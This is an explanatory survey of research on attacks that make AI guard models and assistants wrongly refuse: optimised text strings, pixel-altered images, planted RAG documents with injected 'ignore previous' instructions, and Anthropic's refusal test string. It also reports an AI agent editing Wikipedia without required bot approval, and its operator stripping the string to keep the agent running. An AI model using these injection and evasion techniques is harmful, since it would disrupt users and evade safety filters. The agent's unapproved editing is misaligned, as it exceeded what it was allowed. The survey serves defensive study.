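Black-box strings caused at most 15.5 per cent of requests to be blocked on GPT-4o, and Zhang and colleagues report similarly low rates for Google's Gemini. They suggest the rates are low because these are reasoning models, whose chain of thought is less affected by meaningless text.

GPT-4o is a poor example of this. It can write out its steps when asked, but by default it answers straight away. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason before answering, four months after GPT-4o. The experiment also can't separate reasoning from other differences between the models. GPT-4o is a chatbot, so the attack succeeded only if it apologised instead of answering. A capable chatbot can ignore a few stray words and answer the question, whereas Llama Guard 3 has to judge everything it receives. GPT-3.5, an older chatbot that also doesn't reason before answering, refused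 52.7 per cent of the time, so better training probably accounts for much of the gap between the two OpenAI models. The search was also weaker against GPT-4o because it used replacement words from attacks on other models.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tests how often adding harmless Wikipedia passages changes a guard model's verdict on a harmful question. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B as the guard, switching from low to high reasoning effort reduced these changes by only about half a percentage point. This is indirect evidence, since crafted strings might behave differently. Running the attack of Zhang and colleagues on one such model at both settings would test this. Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes how text can trap a guard model in very long deliberation.

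### Tests on other guards since 2025

The models that Zhang and colleagues attacked all date from 2023 and 2024. Meta released Llama Guard 4 on 29 April 2025 (NVIDIA, *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, 2025), less than three weeks after the paper's last revision. In Meta's in-house tests, which NVIDIA also reports, its ordinary false positive rates ranged from 3 to 11 per cent, and none was higher than Llama Guard 3's. As the earlier versions showed, such figures are a poor guide to resistance to attack. No one seems to have published an attempt to repeat the optimised text attack on Llama Guard 4 or on other text guards of its generation. In August 2026, Shi, Zhou and colleagues still called adversarial false positives "largely overlooked" in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), and their own attack alters images, not text.

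Two studies that did not use an optimised attack show how much added text can matter. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five prompt-injection guards on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, then removed those words and tested again.

| Guard | Harmless prompts blocked, with the words | Without the words |
|---|---|---|
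| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The words made a difference of 30 percentage points for ProtectAI v2 and less than one point for Deepset, which blocked nearly everything anyway. Li and colleagues also report an increase of up to 50 per cent, but that figure comes from comparing two different sets of prompts. The comparison in the table is fairer because only the words change. Nobody searched for the most damaging words, so an attacker who did might get more safe requests blocked.

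She and colleagues tested five guards, including Llama Guard 4, on 1,569 safe questions that sound risky. When they added harmless Wikipedia passages, about 14 per cent of the verdicts changed. Two thirds of the changes corrected a mistake, so the passages reduced false positives overall. The other third, roughly one verdict in twenty, blocked a safe question that the guard had previously allowed. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on these questions least often, which is encouraging, but text written by an attacker to mislead it would be a harder test.

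### Why not do something worse?

An attacker who can edit someone's template could apparently do much more than block their questions, so blocking seems like a waste of that access. They could add instructions that make the chatbot give false answers, or try to get it to reveal private information. If they got in through a serious software flaw, they might control the whole computer.

Zhang and colleagues reply that their attack is stealthier than, for example, shutting down the program. The victim notices that requests are failing but is likely to blame the provider, because the message comes from a real safety filter working as usual. This answer is fair if the attacker wants to disrupt someone's work or drive customers away from a service, but it is less convincing if the attacker wants information, since stealing it quietly leaves the chatbot working and gives the victim even less reason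 to investigate.

The attack makes more sense when the attacker can supply text but can't control the program. Someone who offers strangers a free template should expect a few of them to read it, and they are more likely to notice a plain instruction to send data elsewhere than a few odd words. The blocking string also only has to trigger the guard model, while hidden instructions have to get past it.

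### Two defences and their cost

Zhang and colleagues tested two defences from jailbreak research against their white-box strings. Random perturbation makes small random changes to a request before the guard judges it, to try to stop a finely tuned string from working. Resilient optimisation adds the defender's own text, tuned by a similar search to counteract hostile strings.

Both defences reduced the attack's success rate, though apparently not below 40 per cent, and both made the guard much less accurate even when no attack was under way. It caught fewer than 30 per cent of harmful requests and blocked more than 10 per cent of harmless ones. If a service received 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful, a guard with either defence would catch fewer than 15 of the harmful requests and block more than 95 of the 950 harmless ones.

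Another possible defence is to measure how improbable a request's wording is, since these strings read like nonsense. Zhang and colleagues mention this method but did not test it. Rejecting any request that contains such a string would give the attacker the result they wanted, so the operator would have to remove the suspicious words and judge the rest. The filter may sometimes remove something the user meant to say.

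Zhang and colleagues recommend ordinary protection against software flaws and phishing, and a manual check of the whole chain when many requests fail. A simple check can be to send a plainly harmless question with and without the template. If the question fails only with the template, the template is at fault, and deleting the added string ends the attack. An operator could automate this comparison if the chat program sent the template and the user's words separately. In the setting Zhang and colleagues describe, the program joins them before sending, so the server receives a single piece of text.

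## Altered images that are read as unsafe

The text attack requires an attacker to get a string into the victim's prompt template. Pictures spread more easily because people copy them from the web and upload them to AI services themselves. Some services check these uploads with guard models that judge a picture and the user's question together. Shi and colleagues worked out how an attacker could make such a guard reject harmless requests from strangers.

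The attacker slightly changes the pixels of ordinary photographs, such as pictures of pets or landscapes, then posts them on social media or an image-sharing site, or adds them to an open dataset. Someone uploads one of these photographs to an editing service and asks it to remove the background. The guard model labels the request a violent crime, and the service rejects it. The user has no reason to suspect the picture because it looks normal.

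Shi and colleagues imagine the attacker as a rival company that wants to drive away the service's customers. They also warn that people tired of false alarms may switch the filter off.

### One picture for every question

Let *G* be the guard, *I* the harmless picture, *δ* the change to its pixels and *T* the user's text. The guard returns a verdict and, if the verdict is "unsafe", a category *c*. The attacker wants

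*G*(*I* + *δ*, *T*) = (unsafe, *c*) for every realistic *T*, with no colour value changed by more than *ε*.

Computers usually store each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Shi and colleagues set *ε* to 8 or 16 on this scale, so with *ε* at 8, a red value of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, but can write sample questions and adjust the pixels so that the guard labels all of them "unsafe". On Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's guard for pictures and text, this worked for 96.5 per cent of the sample questions but only 68.7 per cent of new requests about the same pictures, because the pixel changes depended on the wording of the samples.

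Another solution is to alter the picture without using the questions. The guard contains a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, which are similar for pictures with similar content. The attacker chooses an unsafe picture and alters the harmless one until their features are close. Two existing methods of this kind succeeded on only 59 and 62 per cent of the new requests, although the approach should work with any question, because a guard tends to reject the whole request if it rates the picture as unsafe enough. Shi and colleagues think the altered picture copies the colours and textures of the one unsafe picture, which have little to do with why that picture is unsafe.

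Their own method, Unsafe Semantic Distillation, uses sample questions together with many unsafe pictures. It minimises

loss = −ln *P*(unsafe) + *λ* × *D*, where *D* = −ln [(1/*N*) Σ exp(*s*ⱼ/*τ*)].

*P*(unsafe) is the probability that the guard answers "unsafe" to a sample question, *s*ⱼ is the similarity between the features of the altered picture and those of unsafe picture *j*, and *N* is the number of unsafe pictures. The constant *λ* is the weight of the second term, and *τ* sets how much more the closest unsafe pictures count than the others.

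Suppose three unsafe pictures have similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and *τ* is 0.1 (made-up values). They account for about 87, 12 and 2 per cent of the pull on the altered picture. It moves mainly towards the unsafe pictures it already resembles most, so a harmless street scene and a harmless portrait can move towards different groups of unsafe pictures.

Shi and colleagues say that this captures what unsafe pictures have in common. This is only partly true of the formula, which nearly copies the single nearest picture when *τ* is low. The random sampling probably matters as much, because each step uses a fresh batch of unsafe pictures and so no one picture can dominate for long. Variety helps, as the method succeeded 38 per cent of the time with one unsafe picture, 82 per cent with 50 and 85 per cent with 100. Using one picture was less successful than using sample questions alone, which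 suggests that a single target can pull the search in an unhelpful direction.

### Tests with simulated users

Shi and colleagues took 100 everyday photographs from each of two public collections. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write ten requests that a real user might make about each one. For a picture of a teal van, these included reading the lettering on its grille, repainting it red, and writing a paragraph about a travelling artist who carries paintings in it. The researchers did not use these requests when altering the pictures. If the guard blocked a request paired with the original photograph, they replaced that request, so the blocks they counted came from the alteration.

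The table gives the share of these requests that each guard blocked, for one of the collections and the looser limit of 16 levels.

| Guard model | Sample questions only | One unsafe picture (better of two methods) | Unsafe Semantic Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 68.7% | 62.2% | 82.8% |
| LLaVA Guard | 62.3% | 57.6% | 79.2% |
| Qwen Guard | 64.8% | 60.5% | 85.9% |
| ShieldVLM | 62.3% | 58.4% | 75.6% |

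The paper's headline range of 78 to 84 per cent applies only to Llama Guard 3 Vision, across both collections and both limits. The range for all four guards is 70 to 86 per cent. ShieldVLM, which reasons about the picture and the text before giving a verdict, was the hardest to fool, but one model is weak evidence that reasoning helps.

Llama Guard 3 Vision also rejected 75 per cent of the altered pictures in one collection and 78 per cent in the other when they came without a question. A platform that used it to scan photos uploaded without text would therefore have the same problem.

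The attacker can also choose which category the model assigns, by using only unsafe pictures of that kind. When the target was "violent crimes", Llama Guard 3 Vision gave harmless photographs that label 80.6 per cent of the time. When it was "sex-related crimes", the rate was 79.8 per cent. LLaVA Guard gave the chosen label in about 77 per cent of cases. On a service that suspends accounts by category, the attacker can therefore pick the label with the heaviest penalty. Llama Guard 3 Vision has a category for child sexual exploitation, where a false label would do the most damage, but the researchers did not test it.

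All of these results assume a white-box attacker, which is realistic for the guards in the table because anyone can download them, but much less realistic for a company's private guard. Pictures made for one of the four guards fooled the other three only 0.7 to 3.7 per cent of the time, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the guards' different vision encoders. They point out that this benefits a rival company, because its own service would still accept the pictures.

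### Making the chatbot itself refuse

A service without a guard is also vulnerable, because an altered picture can make the model that answers the question refuse. *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this attack, called MLLM-Refusal. The sample-question method in the table above also comes from this paper. The attacker is again a company with a competing product.

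A guard's verdict turns on one word, but a refusal is a whole sentence. The attacker picks a standard apology and alters the picture to make the model likely to produce it. The probability of the sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

*p*(sentence) = *p*(*t*₁) × *p*(*t*₂ | *t*₁) × … × *p*(*t*ᵣ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵣ₋₁).

If each of ten tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence has a probability of only 0.35, so the search has to make every token nearly certain. But the attack can succeed without producing that exact sentence, because any refusal will annoy the user. Shao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 judge whether each answer was a refusal.

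Shao and colleagues tested four open models (LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Qwen-VL-Chat and InstructBLIP) on 100 picture-question pairs from each of four collections, changing the pictures by at most 8 levels. On average, the models refused 93 per cent of questions when the attacker knew the exact question and 88 per cent when the attacker used only general ones. Unaltered pictures caused no refusals in the comparison they report. With general questions, photographs of celebrities' faces caused the most refusals (93 per cent) and pictures containing text caused the fewest (83 per cent). Shao and colleagues suspect that developers train models to handle faces cautiously, which would make refusals easier to trigger.

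The effect can outlast the first question because a chatbot usually keeps the picture in the conversation. The models refused 86 per cent of questions unrelated to the picture. When the researchers repeated a question over several rounds, the refusal rate fell from 88 to about 70 per cent. A user who starts a new conversation without the picture should get normal answers again, but has to guess that the picture caused the refusals.

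As with the guards, the altered pictures had almost no effect on models the attacker had not targeted; the highest refusal rate the researchers mention is 8 per cent. But an attacker can target several models at once. In a test with ten pictures made for three of the models, the refusal rates were 90, 80 and 80 per cent on those three and zero on the fourth. Each picture made for a single model took about 46 minutes on a graphics processor, so one processor could produce around 30 a day.

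These four models date from 2023, but newer ones have the same weakness. *Leave My Images Alone* (2026) uses such alterations to let people stop AI models from analysing their photographs. Phi-4-multimodal, a Microsoft model released in 2025, refused 83 to 89 per cent of questions about the protected pictures. This protection is technically the same as an attack, so a service that removes the alteration to help a puzzled user also removes the protection the photograph's owner wanted.

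### Naming the wrong person

An altered picture can also harm someone who never uploads it. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) made commercial models name the wrong person in a photograph. If the picture shows a criminal, for example, the victim is the person the model names. That person may not use the service and may never learn what it told other people.

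This is a black-box attack. The attacker downloads several public vision encoders, alters a picture of one person until its features in all of them resemble those of another person, and then shows the picture to a commercial model. The researchers altered photographs of ten public figures, making each resemble each of the other nine, which gave 90 pictures with changes of at most 8 levels.

| Model | Named the person the attacker chose | Did not name the person shown |
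|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

Hiding a person's identity was much easier than getting the models to recognise them as a chosen other person. The right-hand column may overstate how well the attack works, because the comparison includes no results for the unaltered photographs, and the models may have failed to recognise some of those too. The middle column probably understates it, because an attacker can try pictures on a private account and publish only those that work.

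To show the possible damage, the researchers altered a screenshot of a news article about a man arrested for drug dealing so that its features resembled those of a photograph of Elon Musk. When asked who the article was about, Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus named Musk in all five attempts. Gemini and Llama named neither Musk nor the real man. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to identify anyone, which is also why the researchers had left them out of the larger test.

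The researchers repeated the test with an article about the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had declined to name anyone in the first test, now named Musk every time, even though Ahn's name was in the headline. Only Llama answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two models had refused earlier because the first article was about a crime. If so, refusing to name people works best as a safeguard where a false name would do the most harm, but two articles are too few to show this.

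Searching the web may not correct the mistake either. Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump, so a model that used it to check its answer could get the same wrong result.

With changes of at most 4 levels, the attack almost never made the models name the chosen person. Altering only the photograph in the article failed on every model, because the models could still read the text around it. Even when the whole screenshot was altered, the model gave the right name if it was asked what the article said. At 8 levels, an attentive viewer can notice the changes in some of the pictures. This casts doubt on the claim by Shi and colleagues that changes of up to 16 levels are invisible, which they support with sample pictures and a computed similarity score, not a test with viewers. But someone who finds a slightly grainy photograph online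 may well use it.

The results also raise doubts about how much protection a private guard gives. The pictures that Shi and colleagues made for one guard hardly affected the others, but those of Zhang and colleagues worked on models that the attackers could not inspect. One likely reason is that Shi and colleagues aimed at one encoder, while Zhang and colleagues aimed at several at once and randomly transformed the picture during the search, so the result did not depend on the details of any one encoder. An attack that makes a model see a different face may also transfer more easily than one that makes a guard reach a particular verdict. Nobody seems to have tested false "unsafe" verdicts with several encoders, so the low transfer rates may be due more to the method than to the guards.

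### Cleaning the picture first

Many services already compress or resize the pictures they receive, which might destroy such fine changes. Shi and colleagues tried simple treatments on pictures with changes of at most 8 levels. The share of requests that Llama Guard 3 Vision wrongly blocked fell from 78.4 per cent to 71.2 with JPEG compression, 67.0 with blurring and 61.4 with smoothing. An attacker who prepared for these treatments could probably get some of the wrongful blocks back. Treatments like these leave a picture nearly unchanged, according to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), so an attacker can calculate the changes almost as if the treatment were not there.

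Shao and colleagues tested three stronger defences on LLaVA-1.5. The first adds faint random noise to every picture. The second, DiffPure, adds noise to mask the attacker's changes, then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. The resulting picture looks natural but loses some detail. The third, adversarial training, trains LLaVA-1.5 further on altered pictures so that it learns to answer questions about them.

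| Defence | Refusals with altered pictures | Correct answers with ordinary pictures | Extra time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 90% | 92% | None |
| Random noise | Near 0% | About 80% | Not reported |
| DiffPure, one step | Under 20% | 82% | 8% |
| DiffPure, two steps | Near 0% | 78% | 13% |
| Adversarial training | About 60% | Much lower than 92% | None reported, but costly retraining |

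The first two defences work, but they make answers about ordinary pictures less accurate. Out of 1,000 questions about such pictures, noise turns about 120 correct answers into wrong ones. Without a defence, LLaVA-1.5 answered only about 3 per cent of questions about altered pictures correctly. If a share *q* of all uploads is altered, its overall accuracy is therefore 0.92 − 0.89*q*. With noise it is about 0.80 at best, so adding noise to everything improves overall accuracy only if *q* is above about 0.13, or more than one upload in eight. Few services are likely to face attacks on that scale. However, this calculation counts a refusal as no worse than a wrong answer. A service that bans people for what they upload would have reason to add noise even if a much smaller share of uploads were altered.

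Shao and colleagues had only 50 altered pictures to train on, so their result is weak evidence about adversarial training in general. It does illustrate a practical difficulty with the method, since the operator has to find such pictures before it can train on them.

An operator could avoid most of the processing by cleaning only suspicious pictures. *VALD* (2026) describes such a defence, in which a quick detector passes most ordinary pictures and sends the rest for closer treatment. A detector that passes more pictures is likely to miss more altered ones.

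Cleaning has also become faster and less harmful to accuracy. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested diffusion-based cleaning on an agent that reads web-shop pages, built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent lost 3 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pages, compared with the 10 to 14 points that LLaVA-1.5 lost with DiffPure. A shortened version took about 1 second per page instead of 46 and worked as well. The agent was right on attacked pages 45 percentage points more often with it than with the best simple treatment that lost the same amount of accuracy. The test was grey-box, which usually means the attacker knows the model but not the defence.

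Attackers who know about the cleaning can do better. DiffPure's developers originally reported that a classifier protected by it still got 70.64 per cent of attacked pictures right on a standard collection of tiny photographs. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), which cites this figure, warns that the random noise in such systems can interfere with the attack used to test them and make a defence look stronger than it is. In *Keep It Real* (2025), researchers took the entire cleaning process into account when calculating their changes to the pictures. They attacked 64 pictures that a protected classifier had got right, and by a worst-case measure it still got only 14.1 per cent of them right. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, also concludes that attacks of this type can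 break diffusion-based defences. The attack in *Keep It Real* took two days on two high-end graphics processors, which a company trying to damage a rival could easily afford.

The same survey found no published attack designed to beat *CoDefend* (2025), whose cleaner learns from pairs of altered and original pictures, but this may only mean that nobody has tried. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes other defences that correct the encoder's features instead of the pixels. These might work against the attack on guards, which works by shifting those features, but Shi and colleagues tested only the three simple treatments.

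An operator who uses a separate guard model can clean only the guard's copy of the picture and pass the original to the chatbot, so that cleaning doesn't make the chatbot's answers worse. The guard may then miss harmful details that the cleaning removed, so it would be safer to run it on both copies. If the guard flags only the original, a person should look at the picture.

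## Planted documents that make an assistant stop answering

An attacker can also stop an assistant from answering without changing anything the user types or uploads. Many assistants look things up before they answer, so anyone who can write to the sources they search, such as reviews, support tickets or wiki pages, can get text into the model's input.

### One question, step by step

Developers call this way of answering retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before any question arrives, an embedding model turns every document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the software does the same to the question, retrieves the *k* documents whose lists are closest to its list, and pastes them into a prompt with the question. A language model then writes the answer.

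Suppose a traveller asks a booking site's assistant whether the rooms at the Harbour Hotel are damp, and *k* is 3. The similarities below are made up.

| Document | Similarity to the question | Retrieved before the attack | Retrieved after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review: mould on the bathroom ceiling | 0.81 | Yes | Yes |
| Review: the bedding smelt damp | 0.77 | Yes | Yes |
| Review: good breakfast | 0.52 | Yes | No |
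| Review: no parking | 0.31 | No | No |
| Review planted by the hotel's owner | 0.92 | Not yet posted | Yes |

Before the attack, the assistant mentions the mould. Both complaints are still in the prompt after the attack, so the owner's text can't work just by displacing them. The search must retrieve the text, and the model must decline to answer after reading it, even though the other documents contain the answer.

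Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call this jamming. They suggest that a business might use it to bury bad reviews, or that a person with a criminal record might use it to keep an assistant from summarising news reports about the crime. Jamming is harder to expose than a false answer because a non-answer contains no claims to check, and assistants decline so often that one more refusal attracts little attention.

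A model may decline because the retrieved documents don't seem to answer the question, or because it treats the request as something it should not help with. A typical RAG prompt produces the first kind of reply by telling the model to answer only from the retrieved documents and otherwise to say that it doesn't know. The traveller might take "not enough information" to mean that nobody has complained of damp, but take a safety refusal to mean that there was something wrong with the question. The operator would look for the fault in the document collection in the first case and in the model's training in the second.

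### Searching for words that stop the answer

The planted document in *Machine Against the RAG* consists of a retrieval part, *d*ᵣ, followed by a second part, *d*ⱼ. The retrieval part is a copy of the user's question. The researchers tested it on 100 questions from each of two collections, Natural Questions (2.6 million Wikipedia documents) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million web documents), with *k* set to 5. The search retrieved the planted document for its target question more than 97 per cent of the time, and never for the other questions. The attacker has to know how the user will word the question, which is realistic if the assistant fills in a standard form or offers a fixed list of questions.

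The jamming part, *d*ⱼ, starts as 50 exclamation marks. In each round, a program picks one position at random and creates 32 versions of the text with different tokens there. It puts each version into the database, asks the question and reads the answer. It keeps the version *b* that maximises

sim(*E*(*A*ᵦ), *E*(*R*)),

where *A*ᵦ is the answer the system gave with version *b*, *R* is the refusal the attacker wants, *E* is an embedding model of the attacker's own, and sim measures how alike two texts' numbers are. If no new version beats the current text, the current text stays. The attacker needs no access to the language model or the search, only to the answers.

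A search took 160 rounds on average, or roughly 5,000 edits and questions per document. On the researchers' own machines, this took about 20 minutes for the smaller models. On a live review site, an attacker would have to rewrite one review thousands of times and wait for the assistant's database to update after each change, which an operator could notice or limit. Preparing the document on a different model would not help much, because documents made for one small model stopped at most 19 per cent of answers on another and at most 13 per cent on eight larger models.

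When the attacker could run the search on the target itself, the documents stopped between 28 and 73 per cent of the answers that six open models had previously given. The table shows results for five of these models on the Wikipedia collection, with one of the two embedding models tested. It also shows a simpler attack, in which the planted document contains only an instruction to ignore the other documents and give a particular refusal.

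| Model | Optimised text, aiming for "not enough information" | Optimised text, aiming for "unsafe" | Plain instruction, "not enough information" | Plain instruction, "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 72% | 90% | 84% |
| Llama 2 13B | 53% | 55% | 90% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 67% | 71% | 47% |
| Vicuna 7B | 44% | 45% | 77% | 90% |
| Vicuna 13B | 37% | 40% | 89% | 48% |

The plain instruction often worked better here and takes no effort to write. It works only if the model follows instructions it finds inside documents, and developers have been training models not to. The optimised text contains no instruction, so that training does not necessarily stop it.

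Shafran and colleagues counted any non-answer as a success, and their search stopped as soon as "I don't know" appeared, whichever refusal they were targeting. The "unsafe" columns therefore do not show how often users would see a safety refusal.

This matters for their claim that safer models are easier to jam. They argue that jamming exploits a model's tendency to avoid harmful statements, and note that Llama 2 7B, which scored best at avoiding toxic language, was also the easiest to jam. But that comparison covers only three models, and they found no such pattern in two other safety rankings. If most of the non-answers were of the "I don't know" kind, Llama 2 may have been the easiest to jam simply because it readily says it doesn't know. It stopped answering 22 per cent of questions when the planted text was just the question and the original exclamation marks, while Vicuna 7B never did.

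The evidence on larger commercial models is limited. The researchers ran the search directly against three of them, with ten questions each, and stopped GPT-4o-mini from answering three questions, GPT-4o from answering one, and Gemini 1.5 Flash from answering three.

### Provoking a refusal with someone else's request

*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MutedRAG, an attack that needs no long search. The planted text again starts with the user's question. It then tells the model to ignore what came before and respond to a new request, which is openly harmful and comes from a public list of things that any well-trained model should refuse. If the attack works, the model refuses that request, and the traveller who asked about damp gets the refusal instead of an answer.

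The attacker never has to query the assistant or edit the text after posting it. But unlike the optimised text of Shafran and colleagues, this attack depends on the model following an instruction in a document. In the basic version, the attacker plants one text per question. In the white-box version, the attacker has a copy of the embedding model and sorts the target questions into groups with similar meanings. The attacker then adjusts the opening words of one text until its embedding is close to those of a whole group.

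Suo and colleagues present this sharing as a main advantage of the attack, since one planted text can stop the assistant from answering several questions. The size of this advantage depends heavily on the document collection. The last four columns below show the number of questions blocked per planted text.

| Collection | Questions targeted | Shared texts planted | GPT-3.5, per shared text | GPT-4, per shared text | GPT-3.5, per single-question text | GPT-4, per single-question text |
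|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 4,232 | 785 | 4.95 | 4.26 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Natural Questions | 2,995 | 1,467 | 1.13 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| MS-MARCO | 6,070 | 2,490 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

HotpotQA, a collection of questions whose answers draw on several Wikipedia articles, was the only collection in which a planted text stopped the assistant from answering more than about one question on average. A shared text is only roughly similar to each question in its group, so the search often misses it. The success rates imply that the search retrieved a planted text for 98 per cent of the HotpotQA questions, but only 68 per cent of those from Natural Questions and 43 per cent from MS-MARCO. Without any attack, the assistant had already declined 43 per cent of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 13 per cent in the other two collections. The researchers excluded those questions,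 but the documents may also have given only weak support for many of the remaining answers, which may have made HotpotQA easier to attack.

Suo and colleagues also compared MutedRAG with texts in which GPT-4 plausibly explained that the information was unavailable. On HotpotQA, with one text per question, those texts stopped GPT-4 from answering 1.6 per cent of questions, while MutedRAG stopped it from answering 79 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to the model's safety training. However, the MutedRAG text contains both a harmful request and an instruction to change the subject, and the other texts contain neither. In *Machine Against the RAG*, instructions alone had stopped several models from answering most of the time. MutedRAG's success rate also includes replies such as "I don't know", so the share of true safety refusals is unclear. Keeping the instruction but replacing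 the harmful request with a harmless one would show how much the safety training contributes.

Both papers tested models from 2023 and 2024, so their success rates poorly predict how often these attacks would work on current assistants, especially attacks that rely on planted instructions.

### The test string that stopped Claude

For a while, attackers could reliably make Anthropic's Claude 4 models refuse by copying a string from their manual. When Anthropic released the models in 2025, it added classifiers that can stop an answer partway through. The developer's software then received a code meaning "refusal" but no message for the user, so developers had to write their own handling for unfinished answers. Anthropic published a string that triggered the refusal every time so that developers could test this handling without writing a forbidden prompt. *The Refusal String Attack*, a blog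 post by an AI agent called TomWikiAssist, compares the string to EICAR, a harmless file that virus scanners flag by design so that people can check that the scanners are working.

The string worked wherever the model read it, not just in a developer's test. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists places where an attacker could plant it, including support tickets, wiki pages, error logs and group chats.

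One copy of the string could disable a whole conversation. A chatbot's software usually stores the conversation and sends all of it to the model with each new message, so once a retrieved page had added the string, the software would send it again every time. The user could ask something harmless and still get a refusal. Anthropic told developers to remove or change the refused turn before continuing, but software that didn't do this kept getting refusals until someone cleared the history.

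In March 2026, Wikipedia's volunteer editors used the string against an AI agent that ran on Claude and edited under the name TomWikiAssist. The agent had been writing articles without the approval that Wikipedia requires for bots. An editor put the string on the account's talk page, where editors leave each other messages. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent stopped responding, and another editor blocked the account. When the agent returned to the talk page days later, an editor tried the string again, but it had no effect.

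The published accounts seem to disagree about whether the string worked. TomWikiAssist's *The Interrogation* (2026), an earlier post on the agent's blog, says it had no effect, and Gizmodo also reported that it failed. The string did fail on the second attempt. The Wikipedian reports that an editor went through the agent's published code and found that the operator had changed it between the first and second attempts. The later post on the agent's blog describes the agent's failure on the first attempt in detail, though an AI wrote the post and nobody seems to have confirmed its account independently.

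According to that post, the agent's session ended every time its scheduled program fetched the talk page, and finding the cause took twelve hours. The logs recorded violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that the agent had done something wrong. The operator took away its Wikipedia task, but the failures continued, presumably because earlier runs had already saved the string in the agent's context. He fixed the problem by clearing the context and replacing the string before the model could read it.

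The editors had a reason to stop this agent, but they could not limit the effect to its work on Wikipedia. Website owners who used the string to keep Claude away had even less control over whom it affected. The blogger Aphyr, tired of AI-generated spam, put it on every page of his site. In his tests, it worked only when he formatted it as code, and Claude often read an older saved copy of a page. When it did work, a user who asked Claude what was on the page saw a notice that safety filters had flagged the chat. That user did not know the string was there and may have had nothing to do with the spam.

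The string no longer appears to work. Frichette reports that Anthropic had disabled it by May 2026. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* no longer listed it by the middle of that month and still does not. This fits Frichette's report but does not prove it, since Anthropic could have stopped documenting the string without disabling it. The rule about stored conversations has not changed, so a refusal that Anthropic's classifiers issue for any other reason still repeats until the software removes its cause.

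### Who goes without an answer

There seems to be no documented case of a planted document stopping an assistant from answering at a clinic, help desk or public office. The discussion below is inferred from how the attacks work.

A help desk is probably the most exposed of the three, because its customers write many of the documents. If its assistant searches old support tickets, an attacker can open a ticket containing the planted text. The next customer with the same fault is then told that there is no information about it, and may pay for a repair that an earlier ticket would have made unnecessary.

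At a clinic, staff write or approve most of the material the assistant searches, so the attacker would need an insider or a web page that the assistant also searches. But a refusal could do more harm there. If a patient asks whether to stop taking a blood thinner before having a tooth out and the assistant refuses to answer, the patient may phone the clinic, which only takes time, or may guess the answer.

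A public office often has a fixed list of questions, which gives the attacker the exact wording. Someone who asks how long they have to appeal a benefits decision and gets no answer could miss the deadline. The harm can also reach people who don't use the assistant. If officials use one to search public complaints, an attacker could keep it from reporting complaints about a particular landlord, and the tenants who made them may never find out.

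The danger is similar when a model checks documents instead of answering questions about them. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes an automated assessment that ends as soon as the model reads Anthropic's test string, before any checks have run. The record can look as if the assessment finished normally. Malware authors have tried a similar trick on AI scanners.

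### Getting the answer back

The most direct remedy is to remove the offending passage and ask again, as Anthropic's rule about refused turns does for a conversation. In a RAG system, the offending document hasn't been identified, but the software could leave out one retrieved document at a time until the model answers. With five documents, this takes at most five more attempts. The unattacked assistant in the MutedRAG tests declined about 13 per cent of questions in two of the collections. At that rate, retrying after every non-answer would add at most about 660 attempts per 1,000 questions.

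Neither paper tested this, and it could fail if two documents were planted, since leaving out either one would leave the other to block the answer. Sometimes a document also blocks an answer for a good reason, such as a warning that the other documents are out of date. The operator should therefore have a person review any document that keeps blocking answers before deleting it permanently.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* also advises developers to retry refused requests on a different model. Retrying may get past an optimised text, which rarely works on more than one model, but a planted instruction could well work on both. The same page warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it.

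Filtering known strings is easy and reliable against attacks like the one on the Wikipedia agent, provided the software also filters its stored history. It can't stop MutedRAG or optimised texts, because their wording changes from one document to the next. Vendors could avoid the problem by putting test signals in a request's settings, which the author of a web page can't change.

The two papers tested several more general defences, and some gave opposite results.

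| Defence | Optimised text (Shafran and colleagues) | MutedRAG (Suo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the question | Success fell to between 2 and 16% | Success rose from 94.7 to 97.1% with one text per question |
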